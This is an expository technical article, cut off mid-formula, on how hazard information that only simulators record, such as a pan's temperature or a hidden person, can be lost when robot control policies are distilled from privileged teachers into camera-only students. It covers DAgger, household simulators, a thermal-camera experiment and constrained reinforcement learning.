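# Hazard information from simulators and its loss when robot policies are distilled to camera-only students

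## Teachers, students and simulator state

Teacher-student distillation is a way of training robots in simulation. Engineers first train one control program, the teacher, on information that only the simulator has, such as the exact position of every object. They then train a second program, the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions using only the robot's own sensors, usually cameras. Only the student is installed on the robot. This works well as long as the camera images show the information the teacher used. It is harder when they don't, and some of the missing information concerns hazards, such as the heat of a metal surface, the voltage on a wire, or a person behind a door.

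### A pan that may be hot

Suppose, for example, that a kitchen robot with one arm and a camera must pick a steel pan off a stove and put it on a shelf. The pan may be hot or cold and looks the same either way. The robot can grasp the pan directly, which is quick, or fetch a heatproof mitt first, which is slow. The simulator where the robot trains stores the pan's temperature as a number, along with its position and weight.

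A policy is the function, in current systems a neural network, that turns the available information into the robot's next action. Reward is a number that scores progress on the task. For example, the robot may gain reward for putting a pan on the shelf and lose a little for each second of delay. Cost is a separate number for harm, such as scorched gripper pads or a burn to whoever takes the pan next. Engineers can combine the two into one score by subtracting cost from reward, but then saving enough seconds can outweigh a burn.

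Simulator state is everything the simulator stores about the scene, including temperature. An observation is what the robot's sensors deliver at one moment, such as a camera image and the joint angles. The observation history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far. If a drop of water hissed into steam on the pan five seconds ago, the history still contains the steam even though the current image shows a dry pan. A belief is the probability of each possible state given that history. After the steam, the probability that the pan is hot should be close to one. Without such a clue, it can only equal the base rate, which is the share of pans that turn out to be hot in situations that look like this one.

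Choosing actions under these conditions is a partially observable decision problem. The state determines what happens next and how it scores, while the policy receives only a partial view of the state. In notation:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, P, g, R, C, \gamma), \qquad o_t = g(s_t)$$

$\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next state given the present state and action, $R$ and $C$ are the reward and the cost, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The function $g$ represents the sensors. *ReDOA* (2026), a paper on camera-based manipulation, and *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set up their training problems with these elements, except that neither separates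 out the cost. The hot pan and the cold pan produce the same image, so $g(s^{\text{hot}}) = g(s^{\text{cold}})$. Privileged information is information that a policy can have in training but will lack on the robot, such as the pan's temperature.

### From simulator state to camera images

The teacher comes out of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The policy acts, the simulator returns rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions with better consequences become more likely. For the pan, the full procedure runs like this:

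1. Engineers start thousands of simulated kitchens in parallel, some with hot pans and some with cold. The teacher's inputs are plain numbers: joint angles, the pan's position, the pan's temperature. If the score penalises burns heavily enough, the teacher ends up grasping cold pans directly and fetching the mitt for hot ones.
2. They run the finished teacher again, this time with a simulated camera where the real robot's camera will be.
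3. At every time step they record the camera image and joint angles together with the action the teacher chose. The temperature does not go into the student's half of the record.
4. They fit the student to these records by supervised learning, the same technique that teaches a network to label photographs. The image is the input and the teacher's action is the label.
5. They put the student on the robot and leave the teacher in the simulator.

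After step 3, the data set contains identical images labeled with different actions, because the teacher based its actions on a number that the images do not show.

*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. The teacher received the forces on the fingertips, the robot's true velocity, the current stage of the task, and the exact positions of objects and tables relative to the robot. The student received colour images and the body readings available on the real robot. It completed 54 of 59 consecutive real-world trials with no further training. All the information the teacher received about the scene concerned geometry and contact, which a camera can at least partly recover.

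Step 4 on its own is behaviour cloning, a term that Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace to Bain and Sammut in 1996. The idea is older: a 1988 system at Carnegie Mellon called ALVINN steered a vehicle with a small network that mapped camera images to driving actions. For continuous actions such as joint movements, the usual training loss is the squared distance between the two policies' outputs,

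$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s_t) - \pi_{\text{student}}(o_t) \rVert^2\,\right],$$

and for a choice among a few discrete actions it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's choice. Neither reward nor cost appears in either formula. In step 4 a student's mistake counts by its distance from the teacher's action, whatever damage the mistake would do.

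### Errors that compound, and DAgger

Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness, even in tasks without hazards. The records cover only the situations the teacher got into, and a good teacher rarely makes mistakes it has to recover from. If the student's reach drifts two centimetres to the left of the handle, no record shows how to correct it, because the teacher never drifted. The student's next action is a poor guess that carries the arm further off. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls this covariate shift, in which the states the student meets stop resembling those it trained on and small errors build on one another.

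*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a student that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the teacher's own states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. A robot arm that chooses twenty actions a second for ten seconds takes 200 steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 40 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound.

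Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A first student learns from the teacher's runs. Then the student takes control, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. Those pairs join the existing data, a new student trains on the whole collection, and the loop repeats. In early rounds the teacher may keep control for a fraction of the steps, so that a poorly trained student does not fill the data with states a better one would never visit. The drifting arm now produces a record that pairs an image of a hand to the left of the handle with a movement to the right. Labelling is tedious for a human teacher, but a network inside a simulator needs only one more evaluation per step, which is a large part of why DAgger suits distillation so well.

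Many practitioners combine the two methods. Xue and colleagues trained on a mixture of runs controlled by the teacher and runs controlled by the student. The teacher's runs give clean examples that get the student started quickly, while the student's runs include the off-course states it must recover from.

Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger reduces the extra loss to about $uT\epsilon_N$. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to later losses if the teacher takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available student on the states that the students visited in training. If the teacher can undo a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra loss grows linearly with $T$. If the mistake cannot be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain behaviour cloning. The error rate $\epsilon_N$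 is small only if some student could match the teacher from its own inputs. DAgger corrects the mismatch between the teacher's situations and the student's, but it adds no information to the student's inputs. For the arm left of the handle, the label may still depend on the pan's temperature, which the image does not show.

Yonghyeon Lee's textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) covers this second error briefly. Lee warns that exact imitation may be impossible when the teacher relies on a fact that cannot be inferred from the observation history. The student then needs more sensors or a response that works without that fact.

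### Why engineers train twice

One way to avoid that risk is to skip the teacher and run reinforcement learning on camera images from the start. The main obstacle has been the memory and time needed to render the images. Singh, Van Wyk and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end RL Improves Dexterous Grasping Policies*, report that a grasping task with an arm and a multi-fingered hand needs 14 gigabytes of graphics memory for 4,096 parallel simulations when the policy receives numerical inputs instead of images. With depth cameras at 320 by 240 pixels, 256 simulations take 44 gigabytes, roughly fifty times the memory per simulated robot. Xue and colleagues found that simulation with rendering is also at least ten times slower than physics alone.

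Running fewer simulations makes learning worse. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the network, from the outcomes of sampled attempts, which are noisy because each depends partly on luck. Averaging over thousands of attempts removes most of the noise, but a few hundred may leave too much. When Singh and colleagues trained on those depth images with work divided among four graphics processors in the usual way, none of their five runs learned to grasp. After they rearranged the processors to fit about twice as many simulations on the same hardware, one run in five got through the full range of training conditions. The rearrangement changed little else, so the comparison is decent evidence that the number of simulations was the bottleneck, though five runs is a small sample.

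The student still needs images, so distillation still requires rendering. Xue and colleagues used 16 graphics processors for the teacher and 64 for the student. Training in two stages avoids rendering during the long period of trial and error, when most attempts fail and the reward gives little information about which action was at fault. Once rendering starts, the teacher supplies an action for every frame, though not necessarily the correct one.

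The other reason for the split is that it makes each half easier to learn. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes it as separating learning to act from learning to see. The teacher doesn't have to learn perception, so it only has to work out what to do. The student is then given the teacher's decisions and learns which image features go with which action. In the pan example, one of those decisions doesn't correspond to any image feature.

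*Learning by Cheating* also gave the recipe its present form, for cars. Chen and colleagues gave one driving network a map with the true positions of lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, then used it to train a second network that had a single forward camera. The teacher itself had learned by imitating a hand-written autopilot. The student was the first to succeed on every task of the original CARLA driving benchmark. A year later, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a four-legged robot. They instead trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, giving it the true shape of the ground, the contact forces and the friction. Their student had no camera, only a history of readings from its joints and motion sensors, which they hypothesized would partly reveal the terrain. It walked through mud, snow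 and running water, none of which had been in the simulator, whereas reinforcement learning without a teacher had failed to produce a walking robot in reasonable time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the robot will walk off a cliff if told to.

Two-stage training has since become routine. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which documents a widely used robot simulator, describes distillation as "a widely adopted solution" to the difficulty of learning perception and control at once, with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning and a student trained with DAgger. The same paper gives the information gap between teacher and student as a reason to train directly on images as well, which is coming to require less computation. For example, You and colleagues trained camera-based policies in a few hours on a single consumer graphics card by running several copies that compute only the physics alongside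 each rendered simulation.

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) pose the most direct challenge in *One Phase Is Enough*. They kept a pretrained image network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train only the small control network behind it, then compared this method with distillation on the same computing budget. On a real arm, the directly trained policy inserted a peg in 66.7% of trials against 23.3% for the distilled one, and aligned a T-shaped block in 76.7% against 30.0%. Both lifted a cube every time. In simulation, under the training conditions, the two were within about 9% of each other. The results use 20 or 30 trials per policy and the best of three training runs for each method, but gaps of more than 40 points are hard to attribute to chance. None of the three tasks involves a hazard that the camera misses, such as the hot pan, so the result is about robustness to a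 changed scene.

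## Which hazards a simulator records and a camera misses

A teacher can learn to be careful with hot pans only if the simulator stores how hot they are. Many robot simulators don't store temperature. They compute how objects move and collide, which is enough for inserting pegs or aligning blocks. *iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) extended a household simulator to include the properties that cooking and cleaning depend on: temperature, wetness, dust and stains, whether an appliance is on or off, and whether an object is whole or sliced.

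### One temperature per object

iGibson 2.0 keeps a single temperature for each object that has one at all. Room temperature is 23 °C. At every step of the simulation, the program does the following:

1. It checks whether the object is close enough to a heat source such as a stove, or inside one such as an oven. Refrigerators work the same way as sources of cold.
2. If the source has a switch, it checks that the switch is on.
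3. If so, it moves the object's temperature toward the temperature of the source. The target temperature and the speed of heating are fixed numbers that annotators chose for each category of appliance.
4. It compares the result with the highest temperature the object has reached so far, and keeps the higher of the two as a separate record.

The paper's formula for step 3 also multiplies the change by the object's current temperature in degrees Celsius. As written, the formula would never let food at exactly 0 °C thaw, so the extra factor is probably a misprint.

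The record from step 4 determines what the object looks like. Li, Xia and colleagues assume that a robot cannot sense temperature directly, so they change the appearance of objects to let a robot with a camera infer it. Food looks cooked once it has passed its cooking threshold, and burnt once it has passed its burning threshold. In their example, a fish next to a stove turns brown and then burns. It still looks burnt after someone switches the stove off and the fish cools to room temperature.

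This is realistic, since burnt fish stays burnt, but the image then reflects the highest temperature the food has reached and doesn't reliably show its current one. A burnt fish straight off the stove looks the same as one that has been cooling for an hour. Food that is hot but still below its cooking threshold looks raw. The only visible signs of current heat are indirect, such as a nearby stove that is on.

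For cooking, the highest temperature the meat has reached is the right one to show. Li, Xia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies on colour and depth images plus the robot's joint readings. These policies cooked a piece of meat in every test without receiving its temperature, although the simulation made the task easier by letting the hand stick to whatever it touched. A robot that has to pick the meat up again afterwards needs its current temperature, which the images don't show.

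The base of a frying pan can be at 200 °C while its handle is cool enough to hold. A simulator that stores one temperature per object also cannot represent this difference, so a teacher trained in it could only learn that the whole pan is hot or cold.

In iGibson 2.0, a pan usually has no temperature. Li, Xia and colleagues judged temperature irrelevant to most tasks with objects other than food, so to save computation and annotation, the simulator tracks it only for categories that can be cooked, burnt or frozen. Appliances that give off heat have only an on/off state. A teacher trained there would grasp every pan with a bare gripper. A student could copy this perfectly from camera images, losing nothing in distillation, and still be unsafe. A small gap between teacher and student is therefore evidence of safety only when the simulator models the hazard.

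### Pans, stoves and steam in BEHAVIOR-1K

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) went further in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities that runs on a new simulator called OmniGibson. Objects in OmniGibson have a temperature if their category has the property "heatable" or one of a few others. The project's catalogue entry for frying pans (Stanford, *frying_pan.n.01*) lists "heatable". According to the simulator's source code (Stanford, *temperature*), such an object warms up near an active heat source and drifts back to the ambient temperature afterwards. A teacher could therefore read the pan's temperature directly from the simulator.

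Stanford's catalogue entry *stove.n.01*, which covers both full stoves and separate burners, lists "heatSource" and "toggleable" but not "heatable". In the scheme that Li, Zhang and colleagues describe, a heat source has only an on/off state. It heats other things toward a fixed temperature for its category (93 °C for a coffee maker, 204 °C for a toaster oven) but has no temperature itself. A simulated burner that went off ten seconds ago is therefore in the same state as one that has been off since yesterday, although a real one could still burn a hand. If the catalogue entry is right, no teacher can learn from this state to avoid a burner that is still hot. The project's documents are not quite consistent about whether a stove is heatable, because a table in the paper classes every rigid object as heatable and the catalogue lists the stove as rigid.

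OmniGibson also differs from iGibson 2.0 in what it shows. According to the simulator's documentation, Stanford's *Object States*, steam rises from an object whenever its current temperature is above a threshold, 75 °C by default. Frozen objects also change appearance, and burning ones show flames. If pans steam as food does, a hot pan in OmniGibson is easy to recognise.

A student trained on simulated pans that steam when hot could learn to fetch the mitt whenever it sees steam. It could pass every test in simulation and then grasp a hot pan in a real kitchen, where a dry steel pan doesn't steam. Even in simulation, a pan between 60 °C and 75 °C would show no steam, though it would be hot enough to hurt someone. More realistic rendering would remove the misleading steam but would not reveal the pan's temperature.

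Having a temperature doesn't make the simulated pan harmful, either. In OmniGibson, objects take up heat from active heat sources, and a frying pan is not one. A gripper that closes on a pan at 200 °C suffers no damage unless engineers write that damage into the cost. The simulator does provide what they need, because it tracks contact as well as temperature. With 60 °C as an example threshold, the cost might be

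$$C(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the bare gripper touches the pan and } T_{\text{pan}} > 60\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

AI2-THOR, another household simulator, had a much coarser temperature scale in version 2.1.0. According to AI2's *Material Properties*, every object is hot, cold or at room temperature, and anything on a lit burner automatically becomes hot. A teacher could tell that a pan was hot, but not whether it was uncomfortably warm or would melt the gripper pads. HAZARD, a benchmark of simulated disasters, gives the robot a temperature signal in its fire scenes. Because this signal is an ordinary observation rather than privileged information, a student does not lose it in distillation, provided that the real robot has a matching sensor.

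Many household benchmarks leave out people. Before running their survey, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed activities that involve other people or live animals, as well as those that require senses other than sight, such as sweetening food. Habitat 3.0, a home simulator from Meta, does include simulated people and stores their exact positions. In one task, a robot must find a person and follow them at a safe distance. The simulator's developers found that policies located the person less often without the person's exact position as an input. Neither iGibson 2.0 nor OmniGibson includes voltage among its object states.

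### When a hazard counts as hidden

A camera can show an object without showing that it is dangerous. iGibson 2.0 counts an object as in view if at least one pixel of the camera image falls on its surface, so the pan on the stove can count as in view whatever its temperature. A useful definition of a visible hazard has to compare what the robot observes when the hazard is present with what it observes when the hazard is absent.

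Let $H = 1$ if the hazard is present and $H = 0$ if it is absent. Let $\tau$ be the last time step at which the robot can still avoid the harm, and let $h_\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_\tau)$ be the observation history up to that point. The hazard is hidden from a student that follows policy $\pi$ if

$$P_\pi(h_\tau \mid H = 1) = P_\pi(h_\tau \mid H = 0) \quad \text{for every possible history } h_\tau.$$

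If the pan's heat is hidden from the camera, the student's recordings from a million kitchens with hot pans would have the same statistics as those from a million otherwise identical kitchens with cold pans, up to just before the gripper closes. A larger network or a longer training run therefore cannot help the student tell hot pans from cold ones before it grips them.

Bayes' rule gives the consequence for the student's belief. If $p$ is the base rate, then

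$$\frac{P(H=1 \mid h_\tau)}{P(H=0 \mid h_\tau)} = \frac{P_\pi(h_\tau \mid H=1)}{P_\pi(h_\tau \mid H=0)} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When the hazard is hidden, the first fraction on the right equals one, so the belief stays at $p$ no matter what the camera records.

Many hazards are only partly hidden from a camera. Suppose one pan in ten is hot, and the camera has earlier seen the pan on a lit burner in 80% of the cases where it is hot and 5% of the cases where it is cold. A sighting multiplies the odds that the pan is hot by sixteen, which raises the probability from 10% to 64%. Without a sighting, the probability falls to about 2%. The sighting is strong evidence, but a robot relying on it would still mistake some cold pans for hot ones and some hot pans for cold ones.

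The overlap between the two distributions also sets a limit on any detector. Define

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{h_\tau} \left| P_\pi(h_\tau \mid H=1) - P_\pi(h_\tau \mid H=0) \right|,$$

which is 0 for a hidden hazard and 1 for one that the history always gives away. On a test set where half the pans are hot, the best possible accuracy is $(1+D)/2$. In the example, $D$ is 0.75, so no detector that relies on the burner sighting alone can be right more than 87.5% of the time.

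The observations in the definition have to be those of the real robot, not the simulated one, or else OmniGibson's steam would count as evidence. The distributions depend on $\pi$ because what a robot observes depends on what it does. For example, a student records the same images for hot and cold pans if it goes straight for the handle, but different images if it first lets a drop of water fall on the steel.

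With this in hand, a given hazard in a given situation falls into one of four cases:

1. It is visible now. The current image shows the hazard itself, like flames on a gas ring.
2. It can be inferred. The current image doesn't show the hazard itself, but earlier frames or other things in the scene change its probability.
3. Only an information-gathering action reveals it. The history carries no clue as long as the robot simply carries out its task, but some extra action, such as turning round or dripping water, would produce one.
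4. The robot cannot recover it. Every sequence of actions available before $\tau$ leads to the same distribution of observations with and without the hazard.

Inferring a hazard from context is less reliable than seeing it directly, because the context that signals a hazard in the simulator may not signal it in a real kitchen, and vice versa. If every hot pan in training is on a stove, the student does not learn that a pan moved to the table may also be hot.

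### From hot pans to live wires

The hot pan can fall into any of these cases. Steel glows visibly only above roughly 500 °C, so in normal cooking the current image doesn't show that the pan is hot. If the robot has just watched someone lift the pan off a lit burner, it can infer the heat from its history. If it enters the kitchen later, it has to test the pan, for instance with water. If it has no water or thermometer and nothing else in the room indicates the heat, the information is unrecoverable.

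A lit burner is easier to detect with a camera. A gas flame is visible unless a pot covers it, and then the knob's position may show that the burner is on. Electric hobs often have an indicator lamp. Similarly, an oven in iGibson 2.0 changes appearance when it is turned on, and in OmniGibson the switch does. After a burner is turned off, the camera may not be able to detect the remaining heat. If the catalogue entry for stoves is right, the simulator state doesn't include that heat either, so the student can't learn from its teacher to avoid a burner that is off but still hot.

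When a person is behind a shelf, the simulator stores their exact position, but the camera records only the shelf. If the person walked there in full view a few seconds ago, a student with access to earlier frames can infer that they are probably still there, but a student that receives only the current image cannot. If the person was already behind the shelf when the robot arrived, the earlier frames do not show them either. The robot then has to look round the corner or approach slowly enough that it can stop after the person comes into view. Slowing down delays $\tau$, the last moment at which the robot can avoid a collision, until after the first image of the person.

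A camera facing forward misses a person behind the robot even when nothing blocks the view. Turning the camera is usually easy, and a second camera at the back would show the person immediately. Memory is less reliable here than with the shelf, because somebody can walk into the open space behind the robot after the camera last faced it. A frame of an empty floor from thirty seconds ago is weak evidence that the floor is still empty when the robot starts to reverse.

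OmniGibson represents water as particles and counts a surface as covered once about 50 of them touch it, but whether a camera can see water on a real floor depends on the light. A puddle on polished tiles visibly reflects the ceiling lamps, while a thin film on a matt surface may not change the image at all from where the robot stands. Moving the camera changes the angle of reflection and sometimes exposes the film. A mop and bucket in the corner also suggest that the floor is wet. A robot can also detect a slippery floor through its feet or wheels, as the four-legged walker trained by Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues had to do because it had no camera. A small slip is a useful observation if the robot can catch itself, but if it is carrying a pot of boiling soup, the slip may already be an accident.

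Live and dead wires look the same to a colour camera. There may be clues nearby, such as a lit lamp on the same circuit or a plug lying outside its socket. The robot could also flip a switch and see whether something turns on. A bare wire coming out of a wall, with nothing else connected, has no such clues, so a robot with only cameras cannot recover the hazard. With a non-contact voltage tester, the robot could recover it through an information-gathering action. Neither of the two simulators stores voltage, so engineers would have to add it to the simulator state before a teacher could treat live and dead wires differently.

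### Two bottles that look alike

The definition implies that a policy can only guess between two situations that look the same to it, however good its demonstrations are, and that a sensor that distinguishes them should remove this limit. This can be tested on hardware, and *Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to a direct test.

Two identical bottles held water, one at about 60 °C and the other at about 20 °C. A robot arm was instructed to pick up either the hot bottle or the cold one. Its policy was a vision-language-action model, which builds on a model trained on images and text and turns camera images and an instruction into movements. People recorded 200 demonstrations by steering the arm remotely, 100 for each instruction.

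A colour and depth camera stood beside the workspace, along with an inexpensive thermal camera, which measures infrared radiation from warm surfaces. Yu and colleagues trained four versions of the policy on different combinations of these images. They replaced any missing image with a blank one in both training and testing. This makes the comparison fair, because no version was tested without a sensor it had used in training.

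They tested each version in 50 trials per condition. The conditions varied the lighting, which they dimmed artificially in the colour images, and a safety filter, a component that alters a proposed movement only when it would break a safety constraint. In this case the constraints concerned distances to the table and other obstacles. The success rates for the bottle task were:

| Images available to the policy | Normal light, no filter | Normal light, filter | Dim light, no filter | Dim light, filter |
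|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 32% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Colour and depth | 24% | 38% | 10% | 12% |
| Colour and thermal | 78% | 86% | 10% | 22% |
| Colour, thermal and depth | 72% | 82% | 56% | 64% |

In normal light without the filter, thermal images raised the success rate from 32% (16 of 50 trials) to 78% (39 of 50). Depth images didn't help, as one would expect for bottles with the same shape.

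A trial counted as a success only if the robot both chose the right bottle and grasped it, so separating the two skills takes a rough calculation. If the version with colour and thermal images always chose correctly and failed only at grasping, a version that grasped equally well but chose between the bottles at random would succeed half as often, in 39% of trials without the filter and 43% with it. The colour-only version achieved 32% and 42%, which is close to what guessing would produce. The filter added between 8 and 14 percentage points in normal light for every version, but it used only distances, so it could not help the robot choose the right bottle.

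The people who gave the demonstrations presumably knew which bottle held the hot water, and their knowledge entered the data through the movements they chose. For the instruction to pick up the hot bottle, the arm goes left in one demonstration and right in another because the hot bottle is in a different place. The colour images are the same apart from the arm's movement, so a colour-only policy is trained on conflicting actions for the same input, like a student trained on the hot-pan records. In the thermal images, only the hot bottle is bright, so the two demonstrations start from different inputs and no longer conflict.

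However, the experiment involved no teacher network, so it is not a case of distillation. It also did not measure harm. Taking the wrong bottle was a failed task, and the 60 °C bottle posed no danger to the arm.

The result is more convincing because Yu and colleagues added a third heated object that had not appeared in any demonstration, so a policy that simply moved toward the warmest spot would sometimes have gone wrong. They also measured the policy's attention, or how strongly each image region affects its output, over ten runs with the instruction to take the hot bottle. The hot object received 53.5% of the attention with thermal input, compared with 16.8% when they masked the thermal image. They take this as a sign that the policy had learned to connect the word "hot" with bright regions, not that it reasons about heat.

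A thermal camera can also miss objects. The policy used the thermal image as a picture of relative brightness, without calibrated temperatures, so an object as warm as its surroundings disappears. Yu and colleagues observed this with the cold bottle, which was close to room temperature and became hard to find once the colour images were dark. This may partly explain why the version with colour and thermal images dropped to 10% in dim light, while the one that also had depth kept 56%. A hot pan on an equally hot stove would be a more worrying example for a kitchen robot.

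Heat can also reveal objects that a colour camera cannot see. In a second task, the robot had to dig up a chicken wing at about 50 °C from under half a centimetre of cat litter. The heat spread through the litter and warmed a patch of its surface. In normal light without the filter, the colour-only version succeeded in 14% of trials and the version with colour and thermal images in 60%. Adding depth raised the second figure to 74%.

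The third task shows that a student whose inputs distinguish a hazard still has to learn which of those inputs to use. The robot had to move toward a box while a mirror showed a reflection of it. A glass mirror reflects visible light but not the thermal radiation from the box, so only the real box appeared in the thermal image. In normal light without the filter, the colour-only version picked the correct target in 2 of 20 trials, and the version with colour and thermal images did so in 12. The version with all three kinds of image did so in only 4, although it also received the colour and thermal images.

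## What caution means in a teacher that knows every hazard

In distillation, a student can copy only the kinds of caution that its teacher shows. Caution can mean any of three behaviours, and a teacher with complete information usually needs only one of them.

### Three reasons to fetch a mitt

Suppose the kitchen robot fetches the heatproof mitt before it picks up the pan. It may do so simply because the pan is hot, in which case it is avoiding a real hazard.

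The robot may also fetch the mitt as a safety margin, because the pan might be hot and an unnecessary trip is better than a burn. A robot also keeps a margin when it slows down beside a shelf that could hide a person, or steers wide of somebody who could step sideways. The margin often turns out to be unnecessary.

The third behaviour is acting to find out whether a hazard is present. The robot lets a drop of water fall on the pan and fetches the mitt only if the water hisses.

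Control theory has long made a similar distinction. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a "certainty equivalence" controller, which treats its best estimate of an unknown quantity as exact. A "cautious" controller acts less forcefully the more uncertain the estimate is. A "probing" controller acts partly to improve the estimate, which can help only if there is a later step in which to use the improved estimate.

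### Why exact knowledge leaves only avoidance

Let $p$ be the probability that the pan is hot, given the policy's inputs. Suppose the penalty is 20 points for a burn and 1 point for the time spent fetching the mitt. Grasping the pan without the mitt then loses $20p$ points on average, so the mitt is worth fetching whenever $p$ is above 0.05. If one pan in ten is hot and the inputs give no indication of which, the policy should fetch the mitt every time.

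For a teacher that receives the pan's temperature, the argument goes as follows:

1. The teacher's input settles whether the hazard is present, so $p$ is always 0 or 1.
2. Training favours the highest expected score. A precaution therefore survives training only if it prevents more expected harm than it costs.
3. When $p = 1$, the mitt costs 1 point and saves 20, so the teacher fetches it. When $p = 0$, the mitt costs 1 point and saves nothing. Keeping a margin is useful only for values in between, which never occur.
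4. A test can pay for itself only by changing a later decision. If $p$ is already 0 or 1, the test cannot change it.

Research on planning under uncertainty supports the last step. Some planning methods save computation by assuming that the state is already known or soon will be. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) points out that such planners place no value on gaining information, and *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) makes the same criticism of one of them. The assumption is usually false for a planner on a real robot, but it is true for a teacher that reads the simulator state, so the teacher is right to skip the test.

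The teacher can also do other things that would look reckless in a person. It can grasp a cold pan at full speed with a bare gripper. If the simulator keeps a person standing in one place for the whole episode, the teacher can pass five centimetres from their elbow. Neither action is risky in the situations where the teacher chooses it.

Each premise can fail. The first fails if the simulator doesn't store the hazard, as with the burner that has just been turned off, or if engineers add noise to the teacher's inputs. The second fails if engineers write a margin into the score, for example by penalising any approach within half a metre of a person. The teacher then keeps its distance from everyone, including people who will never move. The third fails when people walk around, because the present state doesn't determine what happens next.

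### People who may change direction

In the crowd simulator used for *SoNIC* (2024), twenty people walk across a 12-by-12-metre area. Every five time steps, each person's goal has a 50% chance of changing. The people don't notice the robot, so they never step aside for it. Even with everyone's exact position and velocity, a policy could fail to predict where somebody will be two seconds later.

$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is now spread over several possible next states. Here $p$ is the probability that a particular path leads to a collision, and it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even if the policy knows the present state perfectly. The calculation for the mitt applies again, so a margin can be worthwhile.

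Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a margin in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*. Their robot received people's current positions and a prediction of where each person was heading. The full method also kept a running estimate of how far off the predictions tended to be, which grew after each miss and shrank after each success. This estimate set the size of a circle around every predicted position, and training limited how far the robot could intrude into these circles.

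With ordinary reinforcement learning and no circles, the robot collided with someone in 7.33% of episodes and took 12.89 seconds to reach its goal. When the policy received the estimates as extra inputs but trained without the limit, collisions fell to 5.92%. With the limit added, they fell to 2.93%, and the journey took 17.54 seconds, about a third longer than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot was therefore safer with a margin, even though it knew where people were.

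However, the policy did not receive each person's current goal, which the simulator also stores. Some of the margin must therefore have compensated for not knowing people's intentions. A teacher given the goals would still need a margin for sudden changes of goal, though probably a smaller one.

Industrial safety rules separate these two parts of a margin. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the minimum distance between a person and a robot that share a workspace as

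$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves in that time, and $S_s$ is its stopping distance. $C$ allows for a person reaching into the monitored area. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

With exact positions, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are zero, but $S_h$ remains. If nobody measures the person's walking speed and the person is more than half a metre away, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second. A robot that takes half a second to slow down therefore needs 0.8 metres for $S_h$ alone. If the sensors could misplace the person by 10 centimetres, perfect knowledge of the present would remove only those 10 centimetres. A teacher could also shorten the 0.8 metres if it knew that the person was standing still and that people in its simulator never start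 walking without warning.

### Penalties and limits

The simplest way to train a cautious teacher is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behavior from its reward, but the right size for this penalty is hard to judge. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, gave a wheeled robot 10 points for reaching its goal, took away 10 for a collision, and rewarded progress toward the next waypoint at every step. At full speed on a straight course, the robot could earn back the 10 points lost in a collision in roughly two seconds.

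A larger collision penalty doesn't always reduce collisions much. Choi and colleagues trained one policy for a range of collision penalties and tested it on 500 episodes per setting. When the robot's distance sensors covered only a narrow field ahead, doubling the penalty reduced collisions from 1.60 to 1.58 per episode. With sparse coverage in all directions, the same change reduced them from 1.23 to 0.81.

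Another option is to end the episode as soon as the robot does something unsafe, so that it loses all the reward it could still have earned. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) uses this method for a privileged teacher, partly because it removes the need to weigh penalties against rewards. The method works only if the robot has future reward to lose. If every remaining step carries a penalty, the robot can get a higher total reward by crashing early.

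A constrained problem lets engineers specify how much harm is acceptable and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

$J_R$ is the expected total reward of an episode, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. The usual method trains the policy on $J_R - \lambda J_C$ and keeps adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$, known as the Lagrange multiplier. In its simplest form the adjustment is

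$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\},$$

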